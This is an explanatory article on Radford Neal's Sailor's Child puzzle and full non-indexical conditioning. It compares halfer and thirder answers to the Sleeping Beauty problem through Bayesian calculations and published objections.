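# Radford Neal's Sailor's Child problem and full non-indexical conditioning

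## What is the Sailor's Child problem, and why did Neal devise it?

The Sailor's Child problem is a probability puzzle that Radford Neal published in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). It concerns someone who knows that a coin toss decided how many children his father had and wonders whether he is the only one. Neal devised it as a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, an older puzzle about coin tosses and memory loss, hoping the answer would be easier to see without the memory loss.

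In the Sailor's Child problem, a sailor travels regularly between two ports, and in each he stays with a woman who wants to have a child by him. He is reluctant, but eventually decides to flip a fair coin and have one child if it lands Heads or two, one with each woman, if it lands Tails. If it lands Heads, the mother will be the woman whose city is listed first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*. He owns a copy but has never read it, so he has no idea which city that is, and he therefore considers the method fair.

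Suppose that you are this sailor's child. You know the whole procedure, but you have no copy of the *Guide* and do not know the order of the cities. Neither you nor your mother knows whether he had a child with the other woman. How likely should you think it is that you are his only child, meaning that the coin landed Heads?

Neal is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who works on Bayesian inference, neural networks and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for computing probabilities by simulation. His paper addresses four puzzles: Freak Observers, Sleeping Beauty, the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday Argument. The Freak Observers puzzle is how any observation can count as evidence if the universe is so vast that chance produces brains with every possible experience. The Presumptuous Philosopher declares a cosmological theory almost certainly true because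 it implies more observers. The Doomsday Argument is that our early place in the order of human births makes early extinction more likely. Neal proposes the same remedy for all four, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), under which you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists and ignore the further fact that you are that person.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

The question to the child is about credence, which Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, treats as another name for degree of belief or confidence. Credences range from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. The encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms for them. Credences in a set of rival possibilities should be non-negative and add up to 1, and when new evidence arrives, a reasoner should set the credence in each possibility it excludes to 0 and rescale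 the rest so that they again add up to 1.

With two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the second norm leads to Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The new odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is on A than on B. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and fills a bag with two red balls on Heads, or with one red and one white on Tails. You draw a ball and it is red. This was certain on Heads and had probability 1/2 on Tails, so the odds move from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of Heads, and your credence in Heads should be 2/3. Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged. The parties to the Sleeping Beauty dispute all accept this arithmetic, but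 they disagree about what the evidence is.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The Sleeping Beauty problem became widely known through Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had named it earlier, after learning of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed Tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. She cannot tell from the room what day it is. She knew all of this on Sunday. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads?

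Halfers think Beauty's credence in Heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes. She was already sure on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no new information. Thirders think her credence should be 1/3 on any one awakening, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the awakenings would follow Heads.

Elga is a thirder, and his main argument does not rely on the imagined repetitions. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: Heads and Monday (H1), Tails and Monday (T1), or Tails and Tuesday (T2). Suppose first that she learned the coin had landed Tails. She would then be in T1 or T2, and she should give them equal credence because they feel the same to her and belong to the same course of events. So she must also have given them equal credence before she learned how the coin landed.

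Suppose instead that she learned it was Monday. She would then be in H1 or T1. The researchers do not need the result of the toss until Monday night, and Elga argues that it should make no difference to Beauty if they wait until then to toss the coin. In that case, her credence in H1 is her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land Heads, which should be 1/2. So H1 and T1 are also equally probable. Since all three situations are equally probable and their probabilities add up to 1, each has probability 1/3. Heads is true only in H1, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3.

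Elga admits that this is an odd result. Beauty's credence in Heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has ruled out no possible course of events and, on Monday, has not yet taken any drug. He explains that she treats the time as irrelevant to the coin toss on Sunday but as relevant when she wakes. Her credence in Heads would then be 1/2 if she knew it was Monday and 0 if she knew it was Tuesday, and her overall credence is a weighted average of the two.

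David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, argued that Beauty should stay at 1/2, because only new relevant evidence can change a credence and she has none. The other half is split evenly between T1 and T2, at 1/4 each. If someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday, she can rule out T2, and by Bayes' rule her credence in Heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She must now think the coin twice as likely to land Heads as Tails, even though the researchers may not have tossed it yet. Neal calls this ridiculous, because she is in the same position as anyone who has slept well and has to predict a fair toss, and a possible future memory erasure should not matter.

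He also supports 1/3 with a bet, offered to Beauty each time she wakes, that wins her 2 dollars on Tails and loses her 3 dollars on Heads. If her credence in Heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. If it is 1/3, she expects to gain 2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1/3 of a dollar and accepts. Over many runs, accepting makes her money, because she wins twice on Tails and loses only once on Heads. She can work this out on Sunday, and will then want her later self to accept. A halfer can reply that the profit comes from betting twice on Tails, which is a fact about the stakes, so the bet is weaker support than the argument from Monday. Neal's point about the plan still has some force, since with a credence of 1/2 Beauty would refuse on Monday the bet she had wanted on Sunday to accept, even though by the halfer's own account she has learned nothing.

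The dispute continues. According to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, most published positions are thirder. Halfers divide into followers of Lewis, who accept that Beauty's credence in Heads rises to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday, and double halfers, who keep it at 1/2 and so have to give up ordinary updating for such news. Ackermans argues against the Lewisians by giving Beauty a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers would wake her. While she dreams, she has no evidence about the coin and cannot tell the day, so the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday each have probability 1/4. Waking rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, leaving three equally probable combinations, so Heads has probability 1/3.

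He expects the reply that a Beauty with rational beliefs in her dreams is no longer the original Beauty. Halfers have answered earlier variants in the same way, by finding some difference from the original. The Sailor's Child is a much more drastic variant.

### Indexical information, SSA and SIA

T1 and T2 share the same coin result and the same two awakenings, so Beauty could know everything that happens in the experiment and still not know which of the two she is in. She would lack indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's example of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the person with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that person. He had known all along that some shopper was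 making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack in his own cart only because he came to believe that he himself was making it.

Most indexical information causes no trouble in a probability problem, but it can when the hypotheses differ in how many people you could be or how many awakenings you could be experiencing. Neal discusses two principles for such cases, both from the literature on anthropic reasoning, the study of what you can infer from your own existence and position.

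The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the principle that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers, called your reference class. For example, if 70 of the 100 patients in a trial received the real drug, a patient who cannot tell what she received should have credence 0.7 that it was the real one. Her reference class is obviously the 100 patients, but the choice of class is not obvious in the Doomsday Argument. Neal complains that deciding whether to count extinct human species or the other great apes could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten.

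Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If a coin toss creates one person on Heads and two on Tails, a person who knows only this, and that he exists, should think Tails twice as likely as Heads. SIA works together with SSA, so from here on "SIA" means both assumptions and "SSA" means SSA alone.

The two quick answers to Sleeping Beauty follow from these principles if Beauty's reference class is her own awakenings during the experiment. Under SSA, Heads and Tails start out equally probable, and her experience on waking is equally probable under both, so Heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, Tails starts with double weight because it brings two awakenings, so Heads has probability 1/3.

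### Why take away the amnesia?

Neal generally distrusts thought experiments that depend on fantastic assumptions. He argues that people accept such an assumption because it "might be true", then reason from premises that hold only in the real world.

One of Neal's examples is John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle argued that a computer cannot understand Chinese, since a person could carry out its program by hand, manipulating symbols by rule, without understanding a word. Critics object that the person and the room together might understand Chinese. Searle's defenders reply that the person could memorise the whole program and work without the room, and that his head would surely not then contain a second mind that understood Chinese without his noticing. Neal responds that the person would need about a billion times the ordinary human speed and memory for such work, and that nobody has any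 idea what would go on in such a person's head.

Neal makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's Problem, in which a Predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if he foresees that you will not take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. A Predictor who is almost never wrong would probably have to simulate your brain in detail. Then you might be the simulation, in which case your choice does affect what goes into the first box, and the usual argument for taking both boxes fails.

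Sleeping Beauty is a much milder case. Elga had already dealt with the most obvious worry, that no such drug exists, by noting that Beauty only has to believe the set-up is as he describes it. Neal is more bothered that the amnesia encourages readers to imagine the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as duplicates, with exactly the same memories and experiences, and so to think of Beauty as a single mind that happens to exist at two moments. He quotes remarks by both Lewis and Elga that suggest this view.

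The standard description of the Sleeping Beauty problem does not require Beauty's two awakenings to be identical experiences. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and small differences in her heart rate and blood sugar will slightly affect her thoughts. She cannot use these differences to work out which day it is, but they still distinguish the two awakenings. Neal considers perfect memory erasure only mildly fantastic, whereas two awakenings with identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle.

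Neal concedes that he knows of no argument that explicitly relies on duplicates, and says only that the idea seems to influence people's thinking. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim beyond the two quotations. Elga's first step does appeal to T1 and T2 feeling alike, but it seems to need only that Beauty has no clue which one she is in. Still, the Sailor's Child problem easily avoids the issue, because no one would suppose that two half-siblings with different mothers, in different cities, lead indistinguishable lives.

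### How the two problems correspond

Neal suggests thinking of the awakened Beauties as "children" of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday, and the rest of the correspondence between the Sailor's Child and Sleeping Beauty problems follows from that.

| Sleeping Beauty | Sailor's Child |
|---|---|
| Beauty on Sunday | The sailor |
| The Monday awakening, which happens on Heads or Tails | The child in the first-listed city, who exists on Heads or Tails |
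| The Tuesday awakening, which happens only on Tails | The child in the second-listed city, who exists only on Tails |
| Beauty does not know what day it is | The child does not know which city comes first |
| Beauty learns that it is Monday | The child reads the *Guide* and finds his own city first |
| Did the coin land Heads? | Am I his only child? |

The story needs the *Guide* because it plays the role of the calendar in Sleeping Beauty. Without it, nothing in the story would match the fact that Beauty wakes only on Monday if the coin lands Heads. The child can also learn from it later. If he reads it and finds that his own city comes second, he knows that the coin landed Tails, just as Beauty would if she learned that it was Tuesday.

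Two awakenings of one woman are much more closely related than two half-siblings. Neal thinks this difference is inessential, because the only thing Beauty retains from Sunday that matters to the puzzle is common knowledge about the set-up, such as that the coin is fair, and the child has that too. Unlike Beauty, who remembers having credence 1/2 on Sunday, the child did not exist before the toss, so he has no earlier credence to update. Neal takes this to show that Sleeping Beauty was never really about updating beliefs over time, a procedure he thinks dubious anyway for someone who may have lost memories. However, Lewis's argument starts from the Sunday credence, so a halfer who wants to reject the comparison could begin there.

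## What probability do SSA, SIA and FNC give the child?

Neal uses only Bayes' rule to conclude that the child should give Heads a probability of 1/3. The child does not know whether his city comes first in the *Guide*, so his mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child by the sailor if the coin landed Heads, and was certain to have one if it landed Tails. The child's existence is therefore twice as probable on Tails as on Heads. This moves the odds of Heads to Tails from 1:1 to 1:2, so the probability of Heads is 1/3 and the probability that he has a half-sibling is 2/3.

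If he later reads the *Guide* and finds that his city is listed first, he knows that his mother would have had a child whichever way the coin landed. His existence then favours neither result, so the probability of Heads returns to 1/2.

Listing the cases gives the same answers. The coin can land Heads or Tails, and the child's city can come first or second, so there are four equally probable combinations. His existence rules out Heads with his city second. One of the three remaining cases is Heads, so the probability of Heads is 1/3. Learning that his city comes first rules out one of the two Tails cases, which leaves one Heads case and one Tails case and raises the probability to 1/2.

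Counting gives the same figures. Suppose 100 sailors follow the procedure and half their coins land Heads. Fifty sailors have one child and fifty have two, so there are 150 children, 50 of them only children. If all the children read the *Guide*, 100 find their own city listed first, and 50 of those are only children.

Thirders count Beauty's awakenings in the same way, and halfers reply that one should count tosses, half of which land Heads. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, Winkler thinks this reply is somewhat weaker when the question is about the awakening, such as whether today is Tuesday. The child's question is about himself, so it seems natural to count children. But he is an only child if and only if the coin landed Heads, so a halfer can insist on counting tosses here too.

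### SSA and the choice of reference class

Neal does not work out what SSA implies for the child, but the derivation below follows a calculation he makes for Beauty and an imaginary Prince who shares her room.

Suppose first that the reference class contains only the sailor's children, so that it has one member on Heads and two on Tails. A randomly drawn member is certain to be the sailor's child in either case, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. It also stays there if the child knows who his mother is, because a randomly drawn member has a 1/2 chance of being hers on either outcome. The *Guide* does make a difference, because a random member is certain to live in the first-listed city on Heads but has only a 1/2 chance of living there on Tails. If the child finds his city listed first, the odds become 2:1 in favor of Heads, and its probability rises to 2/3. This corresponds to Lewis's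 answer for a Beauty who learns that it is Monday.

Now add N other people to the class, the same people on Heads and Tails. It has N + 1 members on Heads and N + 2 on Tails, so the chance of being one of the sailor's children is 1/(N + 1) on Heads and 2/(N + 2) on Tails. Before he reads the *Guide*,

$$P(\text{Heads}) = \frac{1/(N+1)}{1/(N+1) + 2/(N+2)} = \frac{N+2}{3N+4}$$

Once he knows that his city comes first, the chance of being the child who lives there is 1/(N + 1) on Heads and 1/(N + 2) on Tails, so the probability of Heads is (N + 2)/(2N + 3).

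| Reference class | N | Before reading the *Guide* | After finding his city first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sailor's children | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| His children and both women | 2 | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| All humans | Billions | About 1/3 | About 1/2 |

SSA therefore gives the halfer's answer only with a narrow reference class. Neal finds the intermediate figure of 2/5 doubtful because nobody had proposed it and because it changes with the number of companions. Accepting 2/5 also means giving up the original reason for answering 1/2 in Beauty's case, which was that she learns nothing when she wakes.

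The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who formulated SSA, has compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, which many Bayesians are content to leave to the individual. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express a belief about the world. The sailor's child illustrates Neal's point, since the child could change his answer from 1/2 to 2/5 without changing his mind about the coin, the *Guide* or either woman.

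### Why the class cancels under SIA

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of members it puts in the reference class. With N other people in the class, the odds of Heads against Tails start at (N + 1):(N + 2). SSA then multiplies them by the chance of being one of the sailor's children, and the class sizes cancel:

$$\frac{N+1}{N+2} \times \frac{1/(N+1)}{2/(N+2)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Heads has probability 1/3 for all three classes in the table. If the child then learns that his city is listed first, the 2 in the lower fraction becomes a 1, so the odds are 1:1 and Heads has probability 1/2.

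Neal proves that, in general, the odds under SIA between two equally plausible hypotheses equal the ratio of the numbers of observers who would have your data under each, as long as the reference class includes all such observers. The other members of the class do not affect the odds. To Neal this suggests that two assumptions about a reference class describe the reasoning poorly, even if they lead to the right number.

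### Applying FNC

FNC dispenses with the class. It requires only the probability, on each hypothesis, that someone with exactly your memories exists.

The rule is to condition on all your memories because it is hard to know in advance which ones matter, and omitting a relevant one can make the probability wrong. Neal remarks that you can forecast the weather without considering the name of your kindergarten teacher, but including an irrelevant fact like this does no harm.

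He illustrates the danger with an experiment that has anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number being equally probable. You are one of them, and you flip a coin three times and get Heads, Tails, Tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as probable as one. The factor should be 20, because the particular sequence should be irrelevant and you are 20 times as likely to be selected if there are 20 subjects. If you instead condition on the existence of a subject who got this sequence and also has your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding, 20 subjects become almost exactly 20 times as probable as one, since each extra subject is another chance for such a person to appear. Conditioning on these details therefore gives almost the same result as conditioning on "I was selected" in the ordinary calculation.

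For the sailor's child, let e be the tiny chance that a given child grows up with exactly his memories. These memories identify his mother, so only a child of hers could have them. On Heads she has a child with probability 1/2, and someone with these memories exists with probability e/2. On Tails she is certain to have a child, and the probability is e. Then

$$P(\text{Heads}) = \frac{e/2}{e/2 + e} = \frac{1}{3}$$

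The result is exact for any value of e. If the child then finds that his city comes first in the book, his memories include that fact as well. His city had a 1/2 chance of coming first, and in that case his mother has a child whether the coin lands heads or tails. Ignoring the chance of the extra memory of reading the book, which is the same for heads and tails, both likelihoods are e/2, so heads has probability 1/2.

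Suppose instead that his memories did not identify his mother and could equally well have belonged to a child of either woman. On Heads there is one child who might have them, with probability e. On Tails there are two, and if their memories are independent, at least one child has them with probability 1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e². Heads then gets

$$P(\text{Heads}) = \frac{e}{e + 2e - e^2} = \frac{1}{3-e}$$

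If e is one in a billion, this probability exceeds 1/3 by about one part in nine billion. It differs noticeably from 1/3 only when e is large enough to make duplicates a real possibility. Beauty's case has this second form, because nothing in her experience identifies the day. Tails gives two chances for an awakening with exactly her present experiences, down to the movements of the fly.

A child who conditioned only on the sailor having at least one child would instead give Heads a probability of 1/2, because the sailor is certain to have at least one child whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

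Neal suggests that the child could condition on all his memories and still answer 1/2 only if he added something to them, such as a unique "essence" that he somehow knows he has. A second child would then not make it more likely that someone with his memories and essence exists, since that child would have the wrong essence. But this essence would also have to be as likely to exist on Heads as on Tails. In the sailor's story, that seems to require that the child could have had the other woman as his mother, which is a strong assumption.

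### The mother as a companion

Neal suggests that anyone who still doubts the answer of 1/3 ask the child's mother. She is a companion, meaning a second observer who has all the child's information and whose reasoning can be used to check the child's. She existed before the toss and would have existed whatever its result, so her problem is an ordinary one. She had a 1/2 chance of having a child on Heads and was certain to have one on Tails. Since she did have one, her credence in Heads is 1/3 by Bayes' rule.

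If the child answers 1/2, he disagrees with his mother, who knows everything he knows. Reading the *Guide* together may not resolve the disagreement. If it lists their city first, the mother moves to 1/2, but a child who uses SSA with only the sailor's children in the reference class moves to 2/3. A child who reasons like a double halfer stays at 1/2 and agrees with her from then on.

The Prince plays the same part for Beauty. The researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and give him the same drug between the two days. When he wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake too. If the coin landed Heads, the probability of this was 1/2, since she would be asleep if it were Tuesday. If it landed Tails, she was certain to be awake. He therefore gives Heads a probability of 1/3 and tells her so, and Beauty can find no mistake in his reasoning. Neal then supposes that the Prince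 is behind a curtain, since Beauty can work out his conclusion without hearing it, and asks whether it would matter if he were not there. The mother is a better companion in one respect, because she is already part of the story and needs no drug.

Neal admits that the test cannot always settle a question, because companions who follow the same rule may agree under each of several incompatible rules. For example, if SSA's reference class includes the children and both women, mother and child both answer 2/5. But they agree only because SSA distorts the mother's reasoning to fit the child's. Before she knows whether she will have a child, she has a 2/3 chance of being one of the women on Heads and a 2/4 chance on Tails, so she must give Heads a probability of 4/7 although she knows only that the coin is fair.

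Caie raises a more serious difficulty for thirders in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*. Esme goes to sleep in a red room, and if a coin lands Tails, a perfect duplicate of her will also wake, in a blue room. Adam stays awake in a third room. He and Esme each know exactly what the other knows. Before Esme opens her eyes, she cannot tell whether she is Esme or the duplicate, and by thirder reasoning she gives Heads a probability of 1/3. Adam has learned nothing about the coin and stays at 1/2. Lewis's followers agree with Adam at this stage but move to 2/3 once Esme sees the red room, so only double halfers agree with him throughout.

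A thirder can reply that Esme does not yet know that she is the person Adam is thinking of. Caie considers and rejects a similar reply, because it implies that two people in conversation may be unable to pass on their evidence about the world if one of them is unsure who she is.

The Sailor's Child seems to escape this difficulty. Adam's counterpart would be a reader of the *Guide* thinking of the child in the first-listed city, who was going to exist in any case. This reader rightly stays at 1/2. But he and the sailor's child do not yet have the same information, and the child can easily tell him the name of his city. Both should then answer 1/2 if that city comes first and 0 if it comes second.

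### Can people who share all their evidence rationally disagree?

A halfer can accept the disagreement with the mother and deny that it reveals a mistake. John Pittard, a halfer, defended a view of this kind in 2015. According to Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), Pittard holds that two people should sometimes have different beliefs even though they have the same evidence and can communicate freely. Pittard calls such situations "robustly perspectival".

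*Sleeping Beauty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tries to explain how this could be reasonable. In its example, a coin decides whether an experimenter clones you overnight, and in the morning your friend picks one of two rooms at random and finds you there. She gives Heads a probability of 1/3, since one room would have been empty on Heads, while you give it 1/2. According to the post, she has learned only that some participant is in the room, while you have learned that you in particular are there, and you cannot convey this to her by saying "It's me".

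This is hard to carry over to the sailor's child. His mother knows that she herself had a child, not just that the sailor did, and that child can only be him. The post's argument also relies on what you would observe if you went through the cloning experiment repeatedly and counted the results from your own point of view. A child is born only once, so he has no repeated results to count.

Pittard's own example, the Four Beauties, removes even the difference in position between the two people. Barlow (2025) describes it in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*. Four participants, A, B, C and D, go to sleep, and the experimenters choose one of them at random as the Waker. Three times in the night, the experimenters wake the Waker and a different one of the other three, let the pair talk, and then give them both a drug that erases the memory. Suppose A wakes and sees B. The question is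 which of them is the Waker.

A and B meet exactly once whichever of them is the Waker, so a thirder gives each probability 1/2 of being the Waker. A halfer starts with 1/4 for each participant. If A is the Waker, she has three awakenings, and the chance that this one is with B is 1/3. If B is the Waker, A's only awakening is with B. The weights are therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 for A and 1/4 for B, so A gives herself probability 1/4 and B probability 3/4. B gives A probability 3/4 by the same reasoning.

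Each therefore thinks that the other is probably the Waker, however long they discuss it. Winkler explains that Pittard uses the word "robust" because the two sides have identical arguments, not merely equally weighty ones. Pittard accepts the result, but it is hard to believe, since A and B do not differ in any relevant way, whereas a mother and her child at least differ in whether they were bound to exist. Conitzer adds that a third party could easily profit from the difference between their probabilities by betting with both.

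Some halfers can avoid this particular disagreement. Under the Halfer Rule, which Conitzer examines, you eliminate the possible worlds that your evidence excludes and rescale the probabilities of the rest, regardless of where you might be in them. A and B can both eliminate the worlds in which C or D is the Waker, so they agree on 1/2. The rule also gives 1/2 for the original Beauty, because waking excludes no world. But it gives 1/3 for a child who can identify his mother, because he can eliminate the world in which the coin landed Heads and her city came second, so he agrees with her.

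The rule fails in an example from Conitzer, in which Beauty wakes on both days and sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, without knowing which day it is. If she sees Heads, the rule excludes only the world with two Tails and gives each of the other three 1/3, so her credence that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It would fall in the same way if she saw Tails, so on Sunday she could already predict the drop. FNC keeps her credence at 1/2, because two Heads would give two chances for her exact experience to occur. A halfer can also keep it at 1/2 by treating the present awakening as a random draw from those that actually occur, but this brings back the disagreement between A and B.

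Barlow makes the demand for agreement an axiom, called the principle of equivalent information. It concerns an outside observer, whose existence does not depend on the experiment, and an inside observer, whose existence may depend on it. If they are in contact and have shared everything they know, they should give the same probability to any objective event, such as the result of a toss. Barlow imagines the outside observer telephoning a numbered cell. If someone answers, he learns that the cell is occupied, and the occupant learns which cell she is in.

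In the Sailor's Child, the two cities can serve as the cells and the mother as the outside observer. The child knows which city he is in, so the principle applies to him directly. The probability that the coin landed Heads and his mother had a child is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the probability that she had a child is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so his probability of Heads is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Beauty does not know which day it is, so deriving 1/3 for her requires a second principle, which generalizes Elga's equal credence in T1 and T2. Barlow proves that, under mild conditions, the two principles together allow only the thirder's probabilities. They allow the coin's original probability to stay unchanged only if the number of observers, given that there are any, is fixed in advance.

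Barlow acknowledges that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a difficulty for thirders, though he considers the halfers' problems more immediate and fundamental. His theorem does not refute Pittard, who rejects principles of this kind. But Pittard's position has an odd consequence for the sailor's child, who would have to tell his mother that 1/3 is right for her and 1/2 is right for him, even though she moves to 1/3 simply on the evidence that he exists.

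## When does FNC work, and where does it fail?

FNC works well when your memories are so detailed that nobody else is likely to share them. Neal's experiment with 1 to 20 subjects shows why. At least one of n subjects records your sequence of three flips with probability 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. If you condition only on that event, the probability that there are n subjects rises from 0.0093 for n = 1 to 0.0690 for n = 20. This increase is too small because several subjects in a large group will probably get your sequence, but conditioning on the fact that somebody got it counts them only once.

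Your other memories remove almost all of this overlap. If a subject has a tiny chance e of matching them all, the chance that at least one of n subjects matches them and records the sequence is 1 − (1 − e/8)ⁿ, or almost exactly ne/8. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so the probability of n subjects becomes n/210, which is 0.0048 for n = 1 and 0.0952 for n = 20. Conditioning on the indexical fact that you were selected gives the same figures.

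SIA weights a hypothesis by the expected number of people with your memories if it is true, while FNC weights it by the probability that there is at least one. If C people might have had your memories, each with chance e, the expected number is eC. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)^C, which is very close to eC when eC is small. The two rules therefore nearly agree when eC is close to zero on every hypothesis being compared, which is Neal's condition. They agree exactly, even when eC is not small, if two people could never share your memories, because the number who have them is then either 0 or 1. For example, FNC gives a sailor's child who knows who his mother is a probability of exactly 1/3 that he is the sailor's only child.

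### When Beauty notices very little

Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, worked out what FNC implies when duplicates are a real possibility. Let p be the chance that a given awakening contains exactly the experiences Beauty is having now. Let q be the chance that, if the coin landed Tails, her other awakening matches this one. On Heads, these experiences occur with probability p. On Tails they have two chances to occur, but simply adding the chances would count the case of two matching awakenings twice, so the probability is 2p − pq. Bayes' rule then gives

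$$P(\text{Heads}) = \frac{p}{p + 2p - pq} = \frac{1}{3-q}$$

The answer is 1/3 if the two awakenings are certain to differ and 1/2 if they are certain to be identical. The researchers could guarantee a difference by leaving a white marble by her bed on one day and a black one on the other, in random order. To guarantee identical awakenings, they would have to control everything she perceives, so Van Horn imagines a Beauty who is an AI. He then supposes that she perceives only a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

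| Random bits seen | q | Probability of Heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Two | 1/4 | 4/11, or about 0.364 |
| Ten | 1/1024 | About 0.3334 |

A human Beauty would take in far more than ten bits soon after opening her eyes, so her answer is practically 1/3. But the table raises a problem of principle. Before the AI sees any bits, she gives Heads a probability of 1/2, and she knows she will lower it to 2/5 after seeing the first bit, whether it is 0 or 1. A commenter on Van Horn's post asked why she should not move to 2/5 at once. Normally, your current credence should equal the average of your possible credences after the next piece of evidence, weighted by their probabilities.

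Conitzer's two-coin example uses a foreseeable change like this against the Halfer Rule. FNC avoids the Halfer Rule's wrong answer there only because Beauty has other experiences. If she perceived only the result of a coin and saw Heads, under FNC she would also exclude only the world with two Tails and reach the same wrong answer.

Van Horn replied that the averaging principle applies only to observations that exclude each other. If the coin lands Tails, Beauty may see a 0 on one day and a 1 on the other. The probability that she sees a 0 at some point is 1/2 on Heads and 3/4 on Tails, or 5/8 overall, and the same is true for a 1. These two probabilities add up to 5/4, so they aren't valid weights for an average. If she uses them anyway, she gets 5/8 × 2/5 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2, her original credence.

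This shows that FNC involves no arithmetical contradiction, but it does not really answer the complaint. Just before Beauty sees the first bit, she expects either a 0 or a 1, not both, and she still knows which way her credence will move.

Chris Leong objected in another comment that Van Horn had calculated the wrong probability. The chance that two siblings were both born on a Tuesday is 1/13 if you learn that at least one of them was, but 1/7 if you learn that one picked at random was. Leong thinks Beauty learns what she experiences on a day picked at random from those on which she is awake. Any given string of bits is then equally probable on Heads and Tails, so she should stay at 1/2. Van Horn answered that nobody picks a day at random, since on Tails Beauty wakes on both days.

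However, FNC may also involve a hidden selection. Suppose you ask a couple with two children to bring a son if they have one, and they bring a boy. The chance that both children are boys is 1/3, and it does not change if he mentions that he was born on a Wednesday. If you had asked for a son born on a Wednesday, the chance would be 13/27, because couples with two sons are nearly twice as likely as couples with one to have a son born on that day. FNC treats Beauty's experiences like the request for a Wednesday son, as if someone had specified them beforehand and then looked for an awakening that contained them, though nobody did. This objection undermines the idea that FNC needs no assumptions about sampling, but it does not show that 1/2 is right, because Leong's random day is just as imaginary.

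### Armstrong's copies

Beauty's amnesia complicates her case. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropics: Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC) is inconsistent* (2019) gives an example with a much larger foreseeable change and no amnesia. A universe contains either one copy of you or a large number of copies, with equal probability. The copies start out identical and never communicate, and each sees a series of independent random bits.

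Suppose the large number is 1,000. Before anyone sees a bit, someone with your memories is certain to exist in either universe, so FNC gives each universe a probability of 1/2. After one bit, the odds are 2:1 in favour of the large universe, because a single copy had only a 1/2 chance of seeing that bit, whereas at least one of 1,000 copies was almost certain to. The odds rise to 32:1 after five bits, about 640:1 after ten and almost 1,000:1 after twenty, and you can predict this rise before the first bit appears. SIA gives odds of 1,000:1 from the beginning.

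Armstrong adds that forgetting reverses the process. If every copy forgets all but the last bit, the odds return to 2:1 and the probability of the large universe falls to 2/3. One of his approximations is invalid, but the exact calculation gives the same result.

He had already made a similar charge against SIA in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018). Suppose someone tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately on Tails but a minute later on Heads. During that minute, SIA favours Tails by 2:1, because there are two of you on Tails and one on Heads. After that, there are two of you in either case, and the odds return to 1:1. This change is also predictable, but it happens when the number of people in your position changes. In the random-bits example, nobody appears or disappears, and the copies only look at bits that have no bearing on the size of the universe. The charge therefore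 seems more damaging to FNC than to SIA.

The same post describes a different problem for SSA. Suppose a coin toss creates one copy of you on Heads and 1,000 on Tails, and you know that you are the last of them. SSA favours Heads by 1,000:1, since on Tails you could have been any of the 1,000. You also have a lever that creates another 999,999 copies if the coin landed Heads and does nothing if it landed Tails. If you pull it, SSA favours Tails by 1,000:1, because you are now one of a million copies on Heads, so pulling the lever seems to change the probability of a toss that has already happened.

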